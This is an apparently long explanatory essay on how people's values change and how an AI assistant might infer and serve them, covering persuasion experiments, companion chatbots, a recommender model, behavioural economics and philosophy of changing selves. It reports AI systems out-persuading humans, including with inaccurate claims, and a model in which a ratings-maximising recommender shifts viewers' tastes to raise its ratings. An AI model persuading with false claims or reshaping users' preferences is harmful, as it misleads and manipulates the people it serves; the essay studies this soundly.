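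Larger experiments have since compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

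Compared with the control group, AI systems shifted agreement with a proposal by about 14 points, elite debaters by 8 and ordinary people by 5. The debaters, four of them world champions, had less effect than the AI systems even though they had picked the topics and done hours of paid research. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal and talked to an AI, 48% ended up supporting it.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. This suggests that much of the change came through people's beliefs. If an AI gives someone who cares about children's health many false statistics, she may support a policy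 that conflicts with her own values.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21p more than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave 7p more.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the 2,782 people who answered. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

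Companion chatbots work more slowly, through a relationship that can last for months. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to AI systems that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking systems improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit shrank from session to session. After a month, they had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

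*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The users weren't randomly assigned, though, so unhappy people may simply have stayed with their chatbots longer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) avoids that problem by randomly assigning people either to use the companion chatbot Replika for three weeks or to do something that didn't involve AI.

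All three companion studies focus on well-being or social life, not values. Someone who spends a year confiding in a chatbot might come to care less about friendship, or more about it. Finding out would require repeated questionnaires like those the panel studies use.

### A model of recommendations that change tastes

Recommender systems, such as those that select videos or news stories, can influence a person thousands of times. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) analyses a mathematical model of how this influence affects people's preferences between pieces of content. Its results follow from assumptions about how people respond, not from measurements of viewers.

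The model represents a person's tastes as a list of numbers, *p*, with one number for each feature that content can have, such as humour or politics. A second list, *q*, describes an item. Both are scaled to length 1, so only their directions matter. The person's *affinity* for the item is p·q, which you get by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. It ranges from +1 (a perfect match) through 0 (indifference) to −1 (complete opposition).

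After each recommendation, the person's tastes change in two steps:

p̃ = p + η(p·q)q

new p = p̃ / ‖p̃‖

The first step adds the item to her tastes in proportion to her affinity for it, so her tastes move towards an item she likes and away from one she dislikes. The positive number η (eta) sets how impressionable she is. The second step scales the list back to length 1.

Now suppose the system recommends the same item every time. We can split her tastes into a part that points along *q* and a part at right angles to it. Each recommendation multiplies the first part by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone, and the rescaling doesn't affect the ratio between them. If θ is the angle between her tastes and the item, then after *t* recommendations

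tan θₜ = tan θ₀ / (1 + η)ᵗ

With η = 0.1, two people who start out almost indifferent, one slightly for and one slightly against, end up as opposites:

| Recommendations | Affinity, starting slightly for | Affinity, starting slightly against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 25 | +0.74 | −0.74 |
| 50 | +0.996 | −0.996 |

In the model, people's preferences therefore move towards either *q* or its opposite −*q*, depending on whether their affinity is positive or negative. At an affinity of exactly zero, a recommendation has no effect. If people become less impressionable with experience, the process slows but doesn't necessarily stop. In one version that Dean and Morgenstern analyse, η shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1), and people still reach *q* or −*q*.

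A system designed only to maximise ratings can easily do so here by repeatedly showing the viewer anything she slightly likes. Her ratings will rise because her tastes are changing. Dean and Morgenstern also show how a system could choose a mix of items that keeps her tastes roughly the same, if her tastes are known and the available items are varied enough.

The two attractors depend on the assumption that people move away from things they dislike. If each exposure instead drew everyone a little towards the item, almost everyone would end up at *q*. Dean and Morgenstern also cite evidence that people tire of very similar content. If we represent this boredom by making η slightly negative, both people in the table drift towards indifference.

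The model also assumes that nothing pulls people back towards their original tastes. If the recommendations stop after 25 rounds, the person in the middle column stays at +0.74 forever. That is a strong assumption, given how much the effects of the AI conversations faded. If people's tastes drifted back whenever they put the phone down, a weak stream of recommendations would shift them only while it lasted.

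### Temporary displacement and lasting change

Soon after a push, someone whose values will drift back can look the same as someone whose values have crossed into the other basin of the two-attractor equation. Telling them apart requires checking later whether the shift is still shrinking.

Two of these studies used scales from 0 to 100 and measured the same change twice:

| Influence | Measured | Shift at once | Later shift | Delay |
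|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered survey answers (Strandberg and colleagues) | political attitudes | 12.8 | 4.6 | 1 week |
| Conversation with an AI (Hackenburg and colleagues) | policy attitudes | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months |
| Conversation with a human (Hackenburg and colleagues) | policy attitudes | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5 to 10 months |

Most of each shift was temporary. It's less clear whether the rest will last, because each study measured it only once after the first day. If the AI's effect fades at a constant rate, it halves about every three and a half months and will soon be negligible. If it dropped quickly and then levelled off, the last 1.9 points could be permanent. The same average could also result from one person in 25 moving 48 points permanently while everyone else returned to their original view.

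Even a temporary shift can matter to an outside agent, because Alice could sign a lease or cast a vote while it lasts. An assistant that talks to her every day could also renew the shift before it fades, so it might last for years without her reaching a new stable state. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest that real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI systems.

The new holiday ratings in Sharot and colleagues' study lasted much longer, but ratings can last three years without being stable. People may have kept them only because nothing in the meantime gave them a reason to reconsider, in which case another choice could change the ratings again.

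Rokeach's students are the most likely case of a lasting change in values. But researchers in this tradition hypothesised that confronting people with their value rankings can only change their values in ways that protect their self-esteem and fit their self-image. If so, the students moved towards a position their other commitments already favoured, which could happen even if each student had only one attractor.

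## Can an outside agent find out what a person really values?

If most changes in values are like the one Rokeach's students may have gone through, people have fixed values underlying the ones that change. An outside agent could then serve only the fixed values, but it would first have to identify them from what people do and say.

### Constant tastes and growing skill

The economists Stigler and Becker make the boldest case for a fixed layer in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), where they propose that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When someone's behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices or incomes rather than in tastes.

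Stigler and Becker can do this because they use "price" very broadly. In their model, people don't want goods for their own sake. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they do want, and each of those things has a cost. Their main example comes from the economist Alfred Marshall, who said that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker's listener cares about music appreciation, *M*, and everything else, *Z*, and her utility function U(M, Z) never changes. Her appreciation depends on her listening time and her "music capital", which grows with past listening and education. An experienced listener gets more out of each hour, so the same amount of appreciation takes her less time and she consumes more of it.

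In a simplified version, suppose appreciation equals hours multiplied by skill, and her skill rises from 1 to 4. A unit of appreciation that used to take an hour now takes 15 minutes. Let t be the time each unit takes, and let ε be her elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount she enjoys responds to a change in t. That amount is proportional to t^(−ε), and the hours she spends are proportional to t^(1−ε).

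| Case | Cost of one unit | ε | Amount enjoyed | Hours or doses used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, strong response | a quarter | 1.5 | 8 times | double |
| Music, weak response | a quarter | 0.5 | double | half |
| Heroin, weak response | 4 times | 0.5 | half | double |

Heroin works in reverse because each use makes later doses less effective. The user in the last row takes twice as much heroin for half the euphoria, though their tastes haven't changed. Stigler and Becker's full model also counts present listening as an investment in future skill, which makes it more worthwhile for the young. They similarly argue that older people change less when the world around them changes because they have more skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years to benefit from new skills.

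But in the simplified version, any record of listening hours can be made to fit, because for any ε other than 1, some sequence of skill levels reproduces it exactly. A column in Mises Daily, published by a free-market institute, complains that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence, much as Ammann complained about deeper, constant values. Stigler and Becker themselves admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof", and call it trivial in one sense and demanding in another.

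The complaint goes a little too far, because the theory does exclude something if researchers measure skill separately or limit how it can change. Suppose a woman who had loved opera for thirty years lost all interest in a week, with no change in her hearing, income, free time or information. Her case would be hard to explain, because skill built over decades shouldn't vanish so quickly. Stigler and Becker defend their assumption as useful. A theory based on prices has to fit the rule that people buy less of something when it costs more, whereas an appeal to changing tastes can explain anything. That may be a good reason for economists to look for prices first, but it isn't evidence that anyone's values stay the same.

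The fixed layer would also give an outside agent too little guidance. It consists of things like music appreciation, euphoria and social distinction, and the agent could learn little from it about which sources of these a person has come to care about. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented him from using it. An agent that accepted this would have no reason to treat Frankfurt's unwilling addict differently from the willing one.

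### Removing the mistakes

Another approach accepts that people often choose inconsistently. It treats the inconsistent choices as mistakes and looks for a person's true preferences by reconstructing what they would have preferred without those mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this *preference purification*, a term taken from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, and describes it as common practice in behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to measure people's welfare when they don't choose consistently.

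An outside agent can sometimes find out easily what a person values. If two companies sell identical electricity and a household picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely assume it would rather pay less.

In other cases, it is much harder to tell what a person values. Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. An economist would trust the choosers if they thought that fear of loss distorts judgement, or the sellers if they thought that people underrate a thing until they own it.

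In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but we can't tell from this whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice is the mistake.

Economists have proposed several ways to purify such choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Bernheim and Rangel discard choices made while the person's reasoning was impaired, and rank one option above another only when the remaining choices agree. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once gave conflicting answers to a survey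 about medical risks. They estimate how much the patient overweighted losses and distorted probabilities in those answers, then calculate what the patient would choose without those effects.

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats each human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Their example is Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. They imagine a "SuperReasoner" who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but is otherwise just like Joe. The cake's position might still make him want it more, without any error of logic or memory. Advocates of purification assume that some hidden form of reasoning would give Joe preferences that don't depend on the display, but according to Infante and colleagues, they have never explained what that reasoning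 is.

Hausman responded to this critique, and in *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they had criticised. A later defence, *The econ within or the econ above*, distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which is about how a person reasons, from *structural* rationality, which is about whether her attitudes fit together. If purification only requires structural rationality, economists can use it to hold her attitudes to a standard of coherence without supposing that there is a rational agent inside her.

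This seems to answer the psychological objection, but there is usually more than one way to make a person's attitudes coherent. Infante and colleagues give an example that economists call the Allais paradox. Many people would rather have $500,000 for certain than a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would also rather have a 10% chance of $2,500,000 than an 11% chance of $500,000. Let *u* be the utility of each prize in millions, with u(0) = 0. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, these preferences imply

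u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5) + 0.89 u(0.5), so 0.11 u(0.5) > 0.10 u(2.5)

0.10 u(2.5) > 0.11 u(0.5)

Both can't be true. Reversing either preference would restore consistency, and the theory doesn't tell us which one to reverse.

### Orderly choices from an arbitrary start

Even when a person's choices are consistent, they may not show an agent what the person really values. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay. Their answers had consequences, because each student could end up buying one of the products.

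| Last two digits | Trackball | Cordless keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as those with low numbers. Within each row, though, the prices make sense, and over 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball. Someone who saw only one student's answers would have no reason to suspect that an irrelevant number had affected them. Each fifth contained just 11 students, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but the effect was statistically significant for all six products.

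The students may not have known what the products were worth. So in the next experiment, Ariely and colleagues let 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) hear an unpleasant noise before putting a price on it. Some were first asked whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear noises of different lengths. They sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer: on average, 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 for 30 seconds and 66 for a minute. But the 50-cent group asked for 60 cents overall, compared with 40 for the 10-cent group. The two groups' prices didn't get closer over nine rounds.

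The order in which people priced the noises within a single session also mattered. In an experiment with longer noises, 90 students took part. They asked for $5.16 to hear ten minutes of noise if they priced that length first, but $7.15 if they had already priced two shorter ones. They seem to have chosen a fairly arbitrary first price and then kept later prices consistent with it.

Ariely and colleagues also had people bid against one another in small groups. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started with a high number kept bidding more than groups that had started with a low one. Agreement between people is therefore weak evidence of a true value if the same irrelevant influence has affected them all. The same pattern appeared when no money was involved. When people at Berkeley chose between an unpleasant noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade, those who first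 considered one minute of noise would put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, while those who first considered three minutes would put up with 162 seconds.

However, the starting number had no detectable influence on how people ranked the annoyance of the noise compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. So people may have had a stable dislike of the noise without having a settled price for avoiding it. An outside agent often needs to know this kind of trade-off. It may know that Alice cares about both health and convenience, but it can't plan her meals without some idea of how much of one she would give up for the other.

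People may sometimes not even know whether they like an experience. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec) reports three studies in which people who had tried a sample sometimes had no settled sense of whether it was good or bad. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) say most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to something. This would fit the keyboards better than the noises, since repeated experience with the noises didn't remove the effect.

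### One set of actions, many possible goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that an agent couldn't work out a person's goals from her behaviour alone, even if it knew everything she would do in every possible situation.

A person's *policy*, π, is the complete list of what she would do. A *reward function*, R, represents her goals by giving a number to each action in each situation. A *planner*, *p*, turns goals into behaviour, and includes all her biases and limitations. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

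Suppose that Alice orders salad when she is rested and a burger when she is tired. All five of these explanations predict her orders perfectly:

| Her goals | How she chooses | What would serve her goals when rested | What would serve them when tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | well when rested, badly when tired | salad | salad |
| Bad health | badly when rested, well when tired | burger | burger |
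| To order exactly what she orders | perfectly | salad | burger |
| To avoid exactly what she orders | always picks the worst option | burger | salad |
| None | follows a fixed rule | either | either |

Watching Alice for longer won't help, because the explanations agree about everything she will ever do. They disagree only about which actions are mistakes.

Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any complete explanation has to reproduce Alice's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last three explanations in the table add almost nothing to this description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The "bad health" explanation is hardly longer than the "good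 health" one, because it differs only by two minus signs, one added to the goals and one to the way of choosing.

They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is more complicated than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her in each situation. They offer this as a conjecture, without proof. It also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the intended explanation had a one-letter name. The problem with minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, because however complicated the right explanation is, its exact opposite is about as simple.

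We rely on what we already assume about people, rather than on anything in Alice's record, to rule out the possibility that she is trying to ruin her health and failing whenever she is rested.

### When the person changes while the agent is learning

The theorem takes Alice's policy as fixed and known. In practice, an agent sees a limited number of choices, and her values may change while it is watching. Suppose her share of healthy orders falls from 80% to 60% over a year, and that she chooses according to a common model of imperfect choice:

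chance of salad = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − c)))

Here *h* is how much she values the health benefit, *c* is the extra effort or cost of eating well, and β is how reliably she picks the option she prefers. At least three stories fit her record:

| Story | What changed | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | she cares less about health (*h*) | 2.39 | 1.41 |
| Context | eating well takes more effort (*c*) | 1.00 | 1.98 |
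| Noise | she chooses less reliably (β) | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Each story changes one number and keeps the other two at their starting values (*h* = 2.39, *c* = 1, β = 1). The right kind of help depends on which story is true. If her job has left her less time to cook, an assistant could have salads delivered. If she is exhausted, it could ask her about dinner earlier in the day. If she now cares less about health, trying to restore her old habits would work against her.

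An experiment can rule out some stories. Cutting the cost of salad by 1 would bring her back to about 80% healthy orders under the drift and context stories, but only to about 67% under the noise story. The experiment can't distinguish drift from context, because only the difference between *h* and *c* affects her choices. The assistant would need separate evidence about the effort, such as her work calendar, just as a test of Stigler and Becker's theory needs a separate measure of skill. All of this assumes the formula describes how she chooses.

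Even after deciding that both drift and noise are present, an agent has to decide how much to learn from each new answer. If a value drifts at random and each answer contains independent error, the best weight *K* to put on the latest answer satisfies

K² / (1 − K) = q / r

where *q* is the variance of the yearly drift and *r* is the variance of the error. If the total variance in people's answers is set to 1, the earlier rough fit to the Dutch panel makes *r* 0.45 and *q* about 0.02, so *K* is about 0.19. The agent should move its estimate about a fifth of the way towards each new yearly answer. If it had assumed that there was no error, it would have moved all the way.

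Slow learning works badly after a sudden change. If Alice has a child and her priorities shift at once, an agent that gives each new answer a weight of 0.19 will still have more than half its initial error after three yearly answers. A faster learner would catch up sooner, but would mistake many bad days for real changes in her values. Bardi and colleagues' results on upheaval suggest that the agent could do better by using a higher weight after major events.

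Influence creates a further ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when an advertising campaign gets Alice to buy burgers, one observer can describe her as rationally pursuing a new goal, while another can describe her goal as unchanged and her behaviour as overridden. Both descriptions predict every purchase, so her purchases alone don't settle whether the campaign was manipulative or informative.

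### What could narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann hope that an agent could still infer a person's values from enough data and a small set of what they call *normative assumptions*. People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind, which don't come from observation alone. Examples might be "people are rarely wrong about everything" and "a choice that someone regrets after thinking it over was probably a mistake". An agent's designers could state such assumptions openly, so that other people could dispute them.

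The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, some participants changed their minds about what was rational after researchers argued for one answer to the Allais paradox. An agent that relied on shared assumptions could reach different conclusions about Alice's values depending on whose assumptions it used.

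The assistant could also ask Alice what she wants. Speech is also behaviour, so the theorem still applies, and Alice could in principle always say the opposite of what she wants. But if we assume that people usually mean what they say, their reports rule out many accounts of what they value. Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts would give very different answers if asked whether they wanted help to stop, and the assistant can learn from Alice's first instruction which of her own desires she expected to disown.

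People's reports of their own values are still fallible. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can affect the answers, and many participants in Hall and colleagues' park experiment sincerely defended opinions they had never given. An agent can reasonably give more weight to what someone says repeatedly, in different moods and in response to differently worded questions. The noise experiments suggest some caution even then, because people may repeat an answer to stay consistent with their first one.

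Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help, because the same action can serve different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with an excellent hand who stays in the game against Bob. She may want to win his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. If she stayed in because her cards made her think she would probably win, she wants the money. If she stayed in because Bob's confidence made her think he would probably win, she wants to lose to him. To use this method on a real person, an agent would have to know what the processes in that person's brain represent, which is itself a hard problem.

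Other researchers build human limitations into their models. The simplest models assume that people usually choose the better option but make random errors, as in the formula for Alice's salads. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption fails when the errors are systematic, because a person who makes the same mistake every evening will look as though she wants the result. Evans and colleagues therefore estimate specific biases, such as impatience, together with the person's preferences.

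Suppose a burger is worth 6 to Alice when she eats it, and a salad's benefit is worth 10 but arrives a day after she eats it. Suppose she also divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*, a pattern known as *hyperbolic discounting*. The day before dinner, the burger is worth 6/2 = 3 to her and the salad 10/3, or about 3.3, so she asks the assistant to make sure she eats salad. At dinner, the burger is worth 6 and the salad 10/2 = 5, so she orders the burger. One fixed set of preferences and one bias explain both requests.

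If this explanation is right, the assistant should probably help her eat the salad. But the explanation depends on her impatience at dinner being a bias. Alice could also make the same two requests without any bias, if she simply cares more about pleasure in the evening than she did the day before. Then neither request is a mistake, and the assistant has to decide whether what she wanted yesterday should override what she wants tonight.

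## When values change, which self should decide?

Suppose the assistant has ruled out a bias, and Alice really does care more about her health on one day and more about pleasure the next evening. Suppose it also knows what she will value at every later point in her life. It still has to choose whose values to act on when her earlier and later "selves", as philosophers often call them, disagree.

Some of these disagreements are easy to settle. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines that a friend asks him on Monday which ice cream to deliver on Friday. On Mondays he prefers lemon sorbet, and on Fridays he prefers dark chocolate. He should ask for chocolate, because he wants ice cream for the pleasure it gives him and he'll be eating it on Friday. The choice is harder if he expects a change in what he cares about for its own sake.

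### The present self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that a person should give priority to the values she holds now. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If the young man gave both sets of values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing a petition that could embarrass his middle-aged self. Parfit thinks this would be irrational, because the young man would be giving as much weight to what he now finds worthless as to what he now finds justified.

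Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this. If the young man can predict how he will change his mind on a particular question and believes his later view will be better justified, he has in effect already changed his mind.

Parfit also has doubts about past desires. He imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice, then stops caring about the city when a new passion takes over. If all the desires in his life counted equally, he might have to keep donating to Venice even though he will never want to again. Most people would find that hard to believe. But if a desire can lose its force by being past, it's unclear why a future desire, which isn't present either, should count as much as a present one.

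A sceptic might ask why anyone should trust her present values more than her later ones. Parfit takes this question seriously, but points out that if she shouldn't favour her values just because she holds them now, she also shouldn't favour them just because they are hers. She would then have to give equal weight to the values of everyone else who is as likely to be right.

Parfit's argument is about how a person should regard their own values, and it is much weaker as advice to an outside agent. The young man can't treat his ideals as no better than ones he despises, but his doctor can, because she may share neither set and his present convictions aren't hers to defend.

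### The self who made a commitment

In Parfit's best-known example, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, releases her from the promise and asks her to revoke the document.

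Most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may be right to refuse when he begs, because addiction impairs his judgement. The Russian's judgement is not impaired, so Parfit concludes that his wife can think she is still bound by her promise only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made it to someone else.

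He thinks she could reasonably see it that way. In his view, a person's survival consists largely in connections of memory, intention and character, which can be stronger or weaker. When these connections become weak enough, we can divide a life into successive selves, as historians divide a country's past into periods. The wife loved and married the young socialist, so she may feel that she owes her loyalty to him and that the cynical man now asking for his land back can't speak for the young man.

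Parfit claims only that this attitude is plausible, and some of its appeal may come from the details of the story. The peasants stand to lose the land, and many readers will prefer the young man's ideals. In an earlier version, published in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), the young man asks his wife to regard her future husband "only as his later self". The 1984 version changes this to "only as his corrupted later self". Suppose instead that a harsh young landowner made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and then became generous in middle age. Far fewer people would want her to refuse him, although the promise is just as solemn and his character has changed just as much.

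In a more evenly balanced case of Pettigrew's, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Both wishes are decent, and it's much less obvious that his younger self should be able to bind the older one.

### Advance directives in dementia

An *advance directive* is a person's written instructions for her medical care in case she loses the capacity to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and finds the idea of living with dementia degrading. She writes a directive asking doctors not to prolong her life if she develops it. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect. She enjoys gardening and music, and seems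 to have every interest in staying alive.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sides with her earlier self. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, interests in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from *critical interests*, interests in seeing what one values become a reality. A critical interest can outlast a person's awareness of it. If a sailor cared about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks a person's most important interests are those she defined for herself while she was autonomous, and that respecting them still serves her after she loses the capacity for autonomy because they remain hers.

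The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that the woman's earlier wishes went unfulfilled, but her carers have to do what is best for the patient in front of them. Dresser also suggests that, after such a drastic psychological change, the patient may no longer be the person who wrote the directive. In *Advance Care Planning*, Dresser adds practical reasons for limiting directives. People face barriers to making an informed choice about dementia and are poor at predicting what life with it will be like, and the directive could harm the person living with it.

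The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who also wrote the encyclopedia article, accepts that some loss of capacity could give the earlier self authority, but thinks Dworkin sets the threshold in the wrong place. Her paper *Respecting the Margins of Agency* disputes his claims that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. Dworkin describes autonomy as the ability to have values combined with the ability to act on them in a complicated world, and Alzheimer's disease can damage the second while sparing much of the first. A patient with a failing short-term memory may be too confused to organise a visit from her daughter, yet still value their relationship. Jaworska argues that a person who can still value things keeps her authority, and that her carers should help her put her values into practice.

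I think this describes what carers already do for people with other disabilities. They don't disregard someone's values just because she needs help to act on them.

 

Her reply doesn't cover patients who can no longer value anything. The philosopher Jeff McMahan would let the earlier self prevail in such cases, because she was rational and autonomous and her interests belong to the longer, more unified part of her life. In unpublished work, Jaworska answers that the woman's interest in surviving can outweigh her earlier interest in how her life story ends, because a period of senility can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well.

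People's intuitions about the Russian and the patient depend on what they think gives a self authority:

| Source of authority | Russian landowner | Patient with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Having made the commitment | young socialist | earlier self |
| Being able to form values and act on them | middle-aged man | earlier self |
| Still having values | middle-aged man | later self, if she still values things |
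| Living with the result | middle-aged man | later self |

Someone who sides with both the young socialist and the contented patient needs a further principle, because no row gives both answers. They might say that survival matters more than land, but then they are weighing what is at stake for each self instead of asking which self should decide.

### The self who lives with the result

Dresser's worry about prediction also applies to changes that people choose. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as having a first child, teach a person things she couldn't have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. Choosing rationally, in the usual sense, requires assigning a value to each outcome. Paul argues that if a person wants to decide by what being a parent would be like for her, she can't assign that value until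 she has had the child, and by then she may be judging by different values. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

Critics reply that people can often judge an experience well enough without having had it. For example, people know that being eaten by a shark would be bad. But parenthood is harder to judge in advance, because it delights some people and disappoints others.

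A more promising reply is that she can use evidence about other people. In Pettigrew's framework, her future values are one more thing she is uncertain about. She can estimate how likely she is to become a devoted parent or a regretful one, and average the results. Paul objects that someone who made such a personal decision by consulting statistics about strangers would not be choosing authentically. That may be a good reason to dislike the method, but it doesn't show the method is irrational. The objection is also weaker against an outside agent, which has to rely on evidence about someone else's experience anyway.

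A person may correctly predict that she will be glad she did something and still have no reason to do it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman made this point in 2009 about the thought "I'll be glad I did it". Pettigrew gives a related example. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She clearly ought to wait. Yet if she conceives now, she will come to love that child and will prefer having had them to having had the healthy child she would have conceived later.

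Her gladness would be reasonable, but it would come from an attachment that doesn't exist when she chooses. If she waited, she would love the other child and be glad then too, so expecting to be glad can't help her choose.

Later approval sometimes matters. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and joked that he didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would eat it. The joke works because he already values enjoying his food, so learning to like broccoli would give him more of something he wants now. Deborah's later love for her child gives her no comparable reason to conceive while she has the virus.

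### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew's own answer is to give every self a say. He first rejects three other proposals.

One answer is that a person's underlying values never change, much as Stigler and Becker claimed about tastes. On this view, she always values getting what she prefers at the time, and she should choose the life that best satisfies her preferences at each moment. Pettigrew objects with the example of Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but will stop caring once she has finished it. She would never have what she wanted at the time, so on this theory she should not start, although working towards something she values seems rational. The theory also makes it too easy to abandon one's values, since any change is worth making if the new values will be slightly better satisfied.

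Another proposal is to follow the values a person would like to have. Pettigrew replies that these can change too. For example, a new parent may come to value parenthood and also be pleased that she values it. Like Watson, he sees no principled reason why a person's attitudes towards their values should take priority over the values themselves.

The remaining proposal is that there is one correct set of values, and that when a person's values change, she is changing her opinion about what that set contains. She could then rely on her present opinion, as she does about everything else. For example, someone who has just swallowed magic mushrooms may expect to believe soon that he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew accepts that this proposal would solve the problem, but finds its assumption implausibly strong.

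His account borrows from theories of how a group should make decisions. Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the utilities that a person's selves assign to an outcome *s*, where a *utility* is a number for how much a self values it. Each self also gets a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The combined utility is

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

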